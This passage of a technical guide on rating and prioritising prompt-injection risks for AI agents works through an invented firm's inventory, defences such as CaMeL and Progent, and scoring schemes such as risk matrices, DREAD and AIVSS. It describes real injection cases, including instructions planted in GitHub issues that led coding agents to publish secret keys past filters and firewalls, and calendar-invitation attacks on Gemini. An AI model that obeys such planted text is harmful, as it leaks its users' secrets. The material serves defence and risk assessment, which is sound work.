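- **Tasks whose steps are in the untrusted material.** The planning model cannot plan for "do what the supplier asks in this email" without reading the email. The design either fails at such tasks or has to ask the user to approve the action.
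- **Side channels.** These are indirect signs from which an attacker can work out a secret. CaMeL's own designers demonstrated two.

Garby and colleagues explain how information can leak despite CaMeL's labels. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when an instruction that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret prevents the instruction from running, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Information can also leak through the loop that retries a program after a failure, because the label tracking doesn't cover it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

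Later projects try to fill such gaps. Garby and colleagues built an agent with a machine-checked proof of its label tracking. It resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks and completed about as much work as CaMeL did without its checks. *CaMeLoT* verifies plans before they run, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes building the labels into the programming language, where software could find some errors in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that cross from one agent to another, for example through a shared database. The invented firm has that problem with customers' tickets, and protecting only the support agent or only the coding agent might not solve it.

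A defence that enforces fixed rules may still need to be recorded as only "reduced". Progent, another system outside the model, checks each tool call against a policy, but a language model writes and updates that policy. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the policy-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because its gentler wording also persuaded the agent less often. The share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and they say that one hand-written attack on one weak model proves little. They also argue that nobody has tested CaMeL and similar systems as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defences in their study.

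### The evidence behind a status

The firm records each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, because a mitigation's status is only as reliable as the test that supports it. The complete record for the email row is below, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Reduced, tested with fixed attacks only |
| Defence | Incoming mail filter, release 3.2 |
| Model and harness | Model version 5.1, harness release 2.8 |
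| Test set | 200 messages, written before the testers saw the filter |
| Attempt budget | One attempt per message, with no changes after a failure |
| Result | 4 successes with the filter on, 16 with it off |
| Effect on normal work | The filter blocked 3 of 300 legitimate messages |
| Tester | The firm's security team |
| Date | 2 October 2026 |
| Expiry | 2 January 2027, or the next relevant change |

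The attempt budget shows how hard the testers tried. The tester's identity matters because the near-zero results that Nasr and colleagues overturned came mostly from the people who had designed the defences. The effect on normal work belongs in the record because employees will find ways around a filter that blocks too much of their mail. The protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose similarly measures how much work an agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computation is needed.

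"Blocked by design" and "removed" need different evidence. A "blocked by design" record should contain the policy, the software version that enforces it, and the forms of the harmful call that testers tried. A "removed" record should contain the configuration change and the result of an attempt to use the removed channel or tool.

Four kinds of change can make this evidence obsolete, and their effects depend on the status.

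| Change | Reduced | Blocked by design | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Void | Stands if the block does not rely on the model | Stands |
| New tool | Void | Void until someone checks for a way round | Void if the tool restores the capability |
| New permission | Void | Void until someone checks for a way round | Void if the permission restores access |
| Newly published attack | Void if it could work on this defence | Void if it could get past the enforcing software | Usually stands |

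A "reduced" status no longer holds when the model changes, because the same defence can help one model and do almost nothing for another. Aljumaily and colleagues ran fixed attacks on two small open models and measured how often each model obeyed. Adding a protective prompt lowered the rate from 67% to 65% on the smaller model and from 86% to 55% on the larger one. Neither model is close to current frontier systems, but the difference shows why a firm can't assume that a filter's result on its old model will hold for a new one.

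A new tool can let an attacker bypass a block that still works as intended. If a firm's mail server refused to send files outside, and the firm then gave its mail assistant a web browser, planted text might make the assistant open a web address containing a file's contents. The rule on outgoing mail would not apply to that request. New permissions cause the same problem but are harder to notice, because the list of tools stays the same.

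When evidence becomes void, the row goes back to "open" until someone repeats the test. This sometimes overstates the risk, but it gives the owner a reason to keep the test ready to rerun. The firm adds a three-month limit because a supplier can change a hosted model or filter without telling its customers.

### Fixes that no advisory announces

Vendors do not always announce the flaws they fix, so a firm may not hear about new attacks it needs to act on. In April 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) described attacks on three agents that work with code on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. An outsider could plant instructions in an issue or in the title of a proposed code change, and the agent would then publish secret access keys where the outsider could read them. Anthropic paid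 a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its product 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used, and expanded its security documentation. It also said that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that a different command would give the same result, so the fix blocked one attack but not others of the same kind. GitHub's agent had a filter on sensitive settings, a scanner for secret keys and a network firewall as extra protections, and Guan got past all three. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan supplied more evidence, it called the exposure a known consequence of the product's current design and said it was exploring further restrictions.

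GitHub's reply records a decision about its own product. Although the reply resembles a risk acceptance, a firm that uses the agent still has to make its own decision and name someone responsible for it.

Guan's account covers the bounties and the vendors' replies, but the claim that the flaws received no CVE numbers comes from the press. The Register reported that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and quoted Guan as saying that some users were still on vulnerable versions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported the same. A third article, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, found no entries in the US National Vulnerability Database or GitHub's security advisories at the time. It also reported that all three companies had patched their products, which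 is hard to reconcile with GitHub's statement that it was still looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

The absence of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no known injection flaw. Scanners that compare installed versions with a vulnerability database would have missed all three of these, and a team that had pinned its agent to an old version would have received no warning to upgrade. The invented firm assigns someone to read its vendors' release notes and the main security researchers' blogs each month. After reading Guan's disclosure, the owner of the issue-text row added the attack to that row's next test, even though the firm uses a different coding agent. The firm also asks each vendor whether a reported injection fix blocks only the demonstrated route or the harmful action itself, and records the reply, or the lack of one, with the row's evidence.

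## Combining the ratings into a priority

Each row of the invented firm's inventory now has an exploitability rating, a detection rating and a mitigation status, but the firm has only one security team and must decide which row to work on first. It could look the ratings up in a matrix, multiply or average them as numbers, use a formula built on CVSS, or follow a decision tree. These methods can rank the same rows differently.

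The inventory records the worst action each row can lead to, but not how bad that action is, so the firm adds a harm rating with three levels. Limited harm, such as a small false refund or the disclosure of a customer's orders, affects one customer at a time. Serious harm is the loss of a confidential file. Severe harm gives the attacker a way into other systems, for example through stolen access keys.

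Exploitability and detection are easier to combine, because the firm has measured both as rates. About 2% of attempts through email bodies succeed and staff catch half of those in time, so about 1% succeed uncaught. With 100 attempts a month, the earlier formula gives a 63.4% chance of at least one uncaught success per month. The table applies the same calculation to every row and uses the earlier boundaries of 10% and 50%.

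| Channel | Harm | Uncaught success per attempt | Chance of at least one in a month | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | Serious | 1% | 63.4% | High |
| Calendar invitations | Serious | 4% | 98.3% | High |
| Shared files | Serious | 3% | 26.3% | Medium |
| Issue text | Severe | 0.6% | 26.0% | Medium |
| Repository instruction files | Severe | 8% | 34.1% | Medium |
| Third-party tool descriptions | Severe | 20% | 67.2% | High |
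| Ticket text | Limited | 1% | 18.2% | Medium |
| Attachments | Limited | 3% | 45.6% | Medium |

Including detection lowers attachments from high to medium, while the other seven rows keep the level they had for exploitability alone. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that an attacker keeps trying after staff have stopped them once.

### A risk matrix for Gemini

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, impact on the other and a risk level in each cell. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) uses one to rate 14 threats to users of assistants built on Google's Gemini. In most of the attacks, someone sends the victim a calendar invitation or an email with instructions in its title. The attack begins when the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings or recent mail.

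They adapted their four-step procedure from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They first identified what a user could lose and who might attack. They then rated the impact and likelihood of each threat and looked up the two ratings in the matrix. Finally, they rated the threats again, assuming certain mitigations were in place.

A threat's impact is the highest of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Taking the highest prevents three negligible ratings from diluting a critical loss of privacy. Likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. For a typical attack in the study, the marks are:

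- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, at about the level of a computing degree
- 3 for opportunity, because the attacker can strike at any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for user interaction, because the victim only has to make a common request

These average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". The published matrix then gives the risk.

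| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Four threats were rated critical: streaming video of the user, opening the windows of the user's home, stealing emails, and spreading a worm by email. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14 threats, or 71%, were high or worse. The abstract gives 73%, possibly because it counts two versions of the video attack separately, which would make 11 of 15.

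Thirteen of the 14 threats have the same likelihood, so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. The exception, phishing, is rated only "likely" because the victim also has to enter details on a fake page. A small disagreement about impact can move a threat to another risk level. For disinformation, the study's text describes the impact as minor, which would make the risk medium under the matrix, but the results table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low.

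The likelihood score also leaves out how often the attack works and whether the user would notice it in time, both of which an inventory records. Averaging the six marks causes a further problem, because easy conditions can offset one that almost nobody could meet. An attack that needed restricted spyware would get 0 for equipment, but with 3 for everything else it would still average 2.5 and count as very likely.

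For the second rating, Nassi and colleagues assumed that five mitigations were in place, including isolation between the assistant's component agents and a check on whether outside data changes what the assistant does. They judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The six marks became 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". Six threats fell to medium, four to low and four to very low.

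The improvement is fragile, because one more point on any mark except opportunity, which is already at its maximum of 3, would raise the average to 1.33 and make all six medium threats high. The extra point might well be justified, because contestants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke defences with limited information about them. The five classes of threat also received identical marks, although all five mitigations apply to some classes and only one, a limit on chains of tool calls, applies to misuse of an agent's own tools.

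After the researchers reported the attacks, Google added defences, including more confirmation prompts and new detectors, and said it had validated them in internal tests. But the second rating describes the researchers' proposed combination and is based on their judgement. An inventory row with such evidence should stay "open" until someone reruns the attacks.

### What a matrix hides

The invented firm's own matrix is smaller.

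| Likelihood | Limited harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates five of the eight rows high: email bodies, calendar invitations and all three of the coding agent's channels. It rates shared files medium and the support agent's two channels low. This separates the support agent from the rest, but the security team still doesn't know which of the five high rows to fix first.

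Louis Anthony Cox analysed this weakness mathematically in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. In the other pairs, the two hazards share a level or have levels that do not settle which is larger. He also showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

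The firm's matrix can easily produce such a reversal. Suppose serious harm meant any loss between $10,000 and $100,000. An attack with a 51% chance of success and a loss of $11,000 would be rated high, and one with a 49% chance and a loss of $99,000 would be rated medium. The average loss is about $5,600 for the first and $48,500 for the second. The matrix puts them in the wrong order because their chances of success fall just either side of a boundary, while their very different losses fall in the same column.

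Cox found that the problem is worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier hazards tend to be less harmful. Decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random. Inventories may often have this pattern, since firms tend to restrict who can write to the channels that lead to the worst harm. For example, a public web form might attract constant attempts to get a small refund, while only a few people could write to a channel that leads to a large payment.

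A matrix is still reasonable for a first meeting about a new agent, when most ratings are guesses and the aim is to separate the worst rows from the trivial ones. Finer scales would suggest precision that guesses don't have. The firm should keep the two ratings beside the combined result, so anyone can see whether a row ranks high because an attack is likely or because the harm would be severe.

### Multiplying and averaging marks

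Another common method turns each rating into a number and multiplies the numbers. Failure mode and effects analysis does this with severity, occurrence and detection to get a "risk priority number". If the firm gives 1 to the best level of each rating and 3 to the worst, two of its rows look like this:

| Channel | Exploitability | Harm | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
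| Issue text | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The two rows tie, even though an attack through email loses a file and an attack through issue text can take the keys to other systems. The tie depends on an unstated assumption that going from medium to high exploitability matters exactly as much as going from serious to severe harm. The ratings don't support this assumption, because an ordinal scale gives only the order of its levels, not the distance between them.

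The firm could equally well number the harm levels 1, 2 and 5, since 5 would still be the worst. Issue text would then score 20 and email 12. If it numbered the exploitability levels this way instead, email would score 20 and issue text 12. All three numberings describe the same ratings, so the order of the products depends on the choice of numbers as much as on the risks.

Multiplying the marks also produces many ties. Three marks from 1 to 3 can combine in 27 ways but have only ten different products, and six of the combinations give 6. Shared files score 12, as do two other rows. Multiplying the measured rates earlier did not have this problem, because an attack that works 4% of the time does work twice as often as one that works 2% of the time.

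An average has the same weakness. DREAD, an older scheme for rating software threats, averages marks from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) used it to rate 50 attacks on language models in schools and universities, and rated four critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. The 50 attacks have only eight different scores between them, and ten attacks score 8.5.

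Those ten include attribute inference and denial of service. Attribute inference has a damage mark of 2.5, the level for exposing data that isn't sensitive, while denial of service has a damage mark of 10 because it can halt an institution's work. Attribute inference makes up the difference because it is slightly easier to carry out and to discover. If a university could afford to prevent only one of them, the scores wouldn't help it choose, though it would probably have a clear preference.

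Weighting the five criteria equally also favours easy attacks. In the scoring guide, reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability all depend largely on how much skill or inside knowledge the attacker needs, although Zahid and colleagues describe the criteria as independent. Ease of attack therefore makes up about three-fifths of the score and damage only one-fifth. This helps explain why direct injection scores 9.0 and indirect injection 8.0, even though they gave indirect injection the higher damage mark.

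They acknowledge that the marks are subjective and that other experts would probably choose different ones. They published every mark, so readers can check the arithmetic. For ransomware, they write that raising reproducibility to 10 would bring the score to 9.5 and make the threat critical, but with that change the marks in their table give 8.0, which is still high.

A firm that has measured rates has no reason to convert them to scores and multiply those. Without measurements, a firm could use average scores to sort a long list of possible attacks into those worth discussing and those it can leave for later, as long as it first picks out every attack with severe harm, whatever its average.

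### How AIVSS adds the agent to a CVSS score

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent risks, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on what it finds. For example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool exposes data, but an autonomous agent with that flaw could also read the data and email it to a competitor.

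Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the release of version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It was still the current version in the middle of the year, according to the security vendor Spektion. The score takes two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount that the agent's capabilities add to the score. The CVSS score must come from version 4.0. The factor sum is the total of ten marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its control by plain language, its use of context, how much its behaviour varies, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links to other agents, and its ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using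 the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP works through ten cases. In the tool-misuse case, an attacker injects instructions through the public interface of an agent that can generate and run code. The case has a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9, so AARS is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52. With no mitigation, the total rounds to 9.9. The other nine cases also use the 0.97 threat multiplier and assume no mitigation.

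| Case | CVSS | CVSS band | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | High | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | High | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | High | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
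| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | Low | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The CVSS scores cover four severity bands, but the AIVSS scores cover only two, with seven cases Critical and three High. Rearranging the formula explains why. If *a* is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is:

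CVSS × (1 − a) + 10 × a

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and the number 10. The more capable the agent, the more weight the 10 gets. For the three cases with a factor sum of 6.5, *a* is 0.63, so an extra point of CVSS adds only 0.37 to the result, and the most trivial flaw would score at least 6.3. With the tool-misuse agent's factor sum of 9, the goal-manipulation flaw would rise from 2.1 to 9.0 and become Critical. For a simple agent with a factor sum of 2, an extra point of CVSS adds 0.81, so the scores are compressed much less.

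### Testing the formula with a safer agent

A useful score should fall when the firm makes an agent safer. Suppose the developers of the tool-misuse agent removed or restricted nearly all the capabilities that the ten marks cover, cutting its factor sum from 9 to 2. The score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.5, because the formula cannot produce a result below the CVSS score unless the mitigation factor changes.

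The assessor would also have to rescore CVSS. OWASP justifies the 9.4 partly by the agent's ability to run code and its connection to internal development tools, so removing these should reduce the CVSS impact metrics as well as the factor sum. Both capabilities count twice in the original score, and an assessor who updates only the ten factors will miss most of the improvement.

The factor sum affects the AIVSS score much more when the CVSS score is low. In the goal-manipulation case, cutting the factor sum from 6.5 to 2 lowers the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 3.6, or from High to Low. This fits OWASP's advice that a large gap between the CVSS and AIVSS scores is a reason to restrict the agent before patching the flaw. Firms may get the most from AIVSS by using this gap to spot powerful agents whose individual flaws look harmless.

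Mitigation has the opposite problem, because this one factor can override all the other ratings. Strong mitigation reduces the tool-misuse score from 9.9 to 6.6, which is Medium. The tool-misuse case then ranks below the unmitigated goal-manipulation case at 7.1, in which an attacker gradually makes an assistant give inaccurate answers. That order could be correct if the mitigation stops the code from running. But strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7, so an assessor who chooses that level rules out a High or Critical rating, whatever the flaw or agent.

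The same factor can also understate a mitigation's effect. If software blocked the tool-misuse attack completely, the score would still be 6.6. OWASP set the minimum factor at 0.67 because it judged that no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. It describes the value as provisional and agreed on by its designers, and it plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. A firm using AIVSS would be wise to leave "removed" rows unscored and to treat "blocked by design" as strong mitigation and "reduced" as partial.

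OWASP also explains its pessimistic defaults. An assessor without evidence should assume that mitigation is weak, because defences for agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to bypass. The default threat multiplier is 0.97, almost the same as for a flaw under attack, because an injection is usually ordinary text that anyone can reuse and attackers can use their own agents to turn a published description into a working exploit. Both defaults suit prompt injection. The multiplier matters most for flaws with low CVSS scores. Changing it to 0.50 lowers the score for goal manipulation from 7.1 to 4.7, but the score for tool misuse only from 9.9 to 9.7.

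### What an AIVSS score leaves out

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the scores are ordinal and the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells them to treat scores in the same band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority, but 6.8 and 7.2 do not because they fall in different bands. This advice is sensible, but it leaves all seven Critical cases tied. The AIVSS formula itself breaks the rule against averaging, because it adds ten ordinal factor marks and divides by 10. It treats partial autonomy plus partial memory as equal to full autonomy, and nobody has shown that they carry the same risk.

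AIVSS also doesn't use the measured success rate, the number of attempts available or the share of attacks that staff catch in time, which are some of the best evidence in the inventory. If the firm scored its rows for email bodies and calendar invitations, both would have the same writers, harmful action and agent. They would probably differ only in the mitigation factor, which would be 0.83 for email because of the filter. The email score would not have changed when the new model cut the success rate through email from 30% to 2%.

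The formula suits a company with dozens of agents of very different capabilities, staff who already score flaws with CVSS, and few test results. Such a company should keep AIVSS scores in a separate list, because OWASP says they aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores. In a shared list, nearly every flaw in an agent would rank above similar flaws in ordinary software. For the invented firm, which has three agents and has tested every channel, the formula would discard more information than it added.

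### A decision tree that ends in a deadline

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) applies this method to software flaws, with different trees for different kinds of organisation. OWASP is developing a version for agents and intends it for use with AIVSS, so that the tree turns a severity band into a decision suited to the organisation. If the tree relies heavily on the band, however, all seven Critical cases will start down the same branch.

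The invented firm writes its own tree in the same style and uses the inventory's columns directly. "Likelihood" means the chance that at least one attack succeeds uncaught in a month.

1. Does a current test support a status of "blocked by design" or "removed"? If so, repeat the test when the evidence expires. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is the harm severe? If so, go to question 3. If not, go to question 5.
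3. Is the likelihood high or untested? If so, act today, by suspending the channel if no other defence is ready. If not, go to question 4.
4. Is the test small enough that the likelihood could really be high? If so, run a larger test within a week. If not, fix the row within two weeks.
5. Is the harm serious, and the likelihood high or untested? If so, fix the row within two weeks. If not, fix it by the end of the quarter.

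The table compares the results with those of the product and the matrix.

| Channel | Product of marks | Matrix | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party tool descriptions | 27 | High | Act today |
| Issue text | 12 | High | Larger test within a week |
| Repository instruction files | 18 | High | Fix within two weeks |
| Calendar invitations | 18 | High | Fix within two weeks |
| Email bodies | 12 | High | Fix within two weeks |
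| Shared files | 12 | Medium | Fix by the end of the quarter |
| Attachments | 6 | Low | Fix by the end of the quarter |
| Ticket text | 4 | Low | Fix by the end of the quarter |

All three methods rank tool descriptions first or tied for first, and put the support agent's channels at or near the bottom. They disagree most about issue text. It is one of three rows with a product of 12 and one of five that the matrix rates high, but neither result shows that the rating rests on two successes in 200 attempts. At the upper end of the success rate's 95% confidence interval, the likelihood for issue text would be about 66% instead of 26%. The tree therefore leads to a larger test, an outcome that a single score can't express. The same calculation for repository instruction files gives at most about 47%, so that row goes straight to a fix.

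The tree doesn't do arithmetic on ordinal ratings, so renumbering the levels cannot change its results. Like the matrix, it has sharp boundaries, so likelihoods of 49% and 51% can lead to different deadlines. Its results also depend on how the firm defines harm. If the firm decided that losing a confidential file was severe, email bodies and calendar invitations would both move to "act today", raising the number of vectors in that category from one to three.

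That dependence is easier to argue about in a tree than in a formula. A manager who thinks two weeks is too long for calendar invitations can propose a change to question 2 or question 5, and the firm can see which other rows' deadlines would change. A tree works best when different people have to make the same decisions repeatedly and consistently, as when each agent has its own owner. It takes longer to write than a matrix, and a firm with only one agent may not need it. The invented firm uses the tree to set deadlines and keeps the measured rates beside each answer, so the owners of the three rows due within two weeks can agree on which to fix first.

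## Checking whether the ratings can be trusted

The invented firm bases its deadlines on its ratings, so unreliable ratings make the deadlines unreliable too. Two competent people may rate the same row differently, a scale may give nearly every row the same rating, or the ratings may have little to do with which attacks cause losses. Each problem needs its own test. Agreement between raters, for example, doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because they may share a mistaken belief.

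### Do two raters give the same answer?

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person scored four flaws under version 3.1. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker leaves malicious code on a web page and the code runs whenever someone visits. Of those who scored it, 58% said the attack required user interaction and the rest said it didn't. FIRST's official examples count the visit as interaction. Anyone scoring EchoLeak faces much the same question, because that attack began when an employee asked Copilot something ordinary.

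Raters also split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope, which records whether an attack can affect components beyond the vulnerable one. CVSS 4.0 has no Scope metric and divides user interaction into passive and active. These changes may have removed some of the disagreements, but the study used version 3.1 and so can't show whether they did.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% of these participants changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. The near-even split suggests inconsistency rather than a general shift towards higher or lower ratings.

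Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants chose the officially correct value. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, though they may just have been more careful. Even so, putting the definitions next to the rating form takes almost no effort, and about 30% of participants had never read them.

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer, looks better than it should when most cases deserve the same rating. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

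kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses AIVSS to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents make purchases for their users, and rates only 8 of them High. If the other 40 were all Medium, two people who assigned the bands at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time, so two raters who agreed on 90% of the threats would have a kappa of only 0.64. Strict scoring rules may make real agreement easier to reach. For example, the researchers gave marks for self-modification only if the agent could change its own code, instructions or settings while running.

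However, agreement on the inputs doesn't make the formula right. The researchers used AIVSS version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the threat multiplier. In one of their threats, a single agent reuses a payment authorisation that should work only once. With a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4, this threat scores 6.3 (Medium) under version 0.5. The same inputs give 9.3 (Critical) under version 0.8, which is two bands higher.

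Different scoring systems barely agree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS and SSVC with Microsoft's Exploitability Index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. Kappa was close to zero for pairs such as CVSS and EPSS. This is partly because the researchers sorted those scores into ten bins, and ordinary kappa treats scores in neighbouring bins as complete disagreement. The systems also measure different things, so a firm can't use EPSS to check its CVSS scores.

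### Can a scale tell attacks apart?

A team that rated every row "high" would pass any test of raw agreement. AIVSS's ratings of OWASP's ten worked cases were nearly as uniform, with all ten scored High or Critical.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well four older scoring systems (CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and OWASP's Risk Rating) distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Scoring them all by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI do it. They averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result, and reviewed the reasoning themselves.

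Mansour Bahar and Wazan then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical marks they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the categories in CVSS and SSVC they used entropy, which is zero if every attack gets the same value and highest if the attacks are spread evenly across the possible values. The scores varied little. General factors separated the attacks better than factors tied to a particular technical context or a fixed set of values. They concluded that the older systems suit these attacks poorly and called for more flexible ones.

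That conclusion may be right, but the design alone could have produced the small variation. Averaging hides disagreement. For example, marks of 2, 5 and 8 for one attack and 5, 5 and 5 for another both become 5. The coefficient of variation also depends on the size of the marks. Marks of 8, 9 and 10 have the same spread as marks of 1, 2 and 3, but a coefficient of 9% rather than 41%. A factor on which most attacks score highly will therefore look less useful than it is. More variation wouldn't prove that a scale works either, because random marks also vary a great deal.

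Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their AI raters against human scores for nine ordinary software flaws. By a count of their published values, the raters matched every CVSS value for seven of the nine flaws, but every SSVC value for only one. They attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original scoring, such as attackers losing interest in an old flaw. That could explain two of the nine differing SSVC values, but the other seven concern matters such as technical impact, which don't depend on attackers' interest.

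Another reason to doubt the CVSS matches is that the models may have remembered the scores. The nine flaws have identifiers from 2014 to 2019, so their scores had probably been public for years before these models were trained. The models couldn't have remembered scores for the 56 attacks, which nobody had scored before.

Even perfect raters would struggle with some of these scores, because an attack described in a research paper isn't tied to a particular agent. Prompt injection against a chatbot with no tools might produce a rude reply, while the same text sent to the invented firm's mail assistant could lose a confidential file. Scores for types of attack will bunch together if the differences between them depend on the deployment. An inventory avoids this by rating each channel on a specific agent.

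A firm can test its own scale by rating pairs of cases that it knows are different. The invented firm could rate third-party tool descriptions twice, once as they are, with 25% of attempts succeeding, and once as if it had removed every third-party tool. If the two ratings were the same, the scale would be useless for that row. The firm's exploitability scale passes this test but is coarse, because its high band contains both attachments, with a 71.0% monthly chance of at least one success, and calendar invitations, with a 99.4% chance.

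### Do the ratings match what happens?

For ordinary software, a flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether attackers will exploit it. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites an analysis of roughly 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records, which found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. EPSS is a forecast, and FIRST says that CVSS measures severity rather than risk, so this isn't exactly a failure of CVSS, but it is a good reason not to assume that a flaw with a severity score of 9 is likely to be exploited.

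The most ambitious comparison for language models comes from OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 4 August. Earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Prompt injection came first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

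A risk with a low incident score can still rank first because the vote supplies most of the blended score. Suppose, with invented scores, that one risk gets 1.0 on the vote and 0.2 on incidents, and another gets 0.7 and 0.9. Their blended scores are 0.80 and 0.75, so the voters' favourite stays ahead. The published order therefore can't serve as a test of the vote, which requires comparing the vote ranking directly with the incident ranking.

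*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), compares the ranking from the vote with the ranking from incidents. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP project, but the analysis is not an official release. They found a kappa of about 0.20, with a 90% interval that includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

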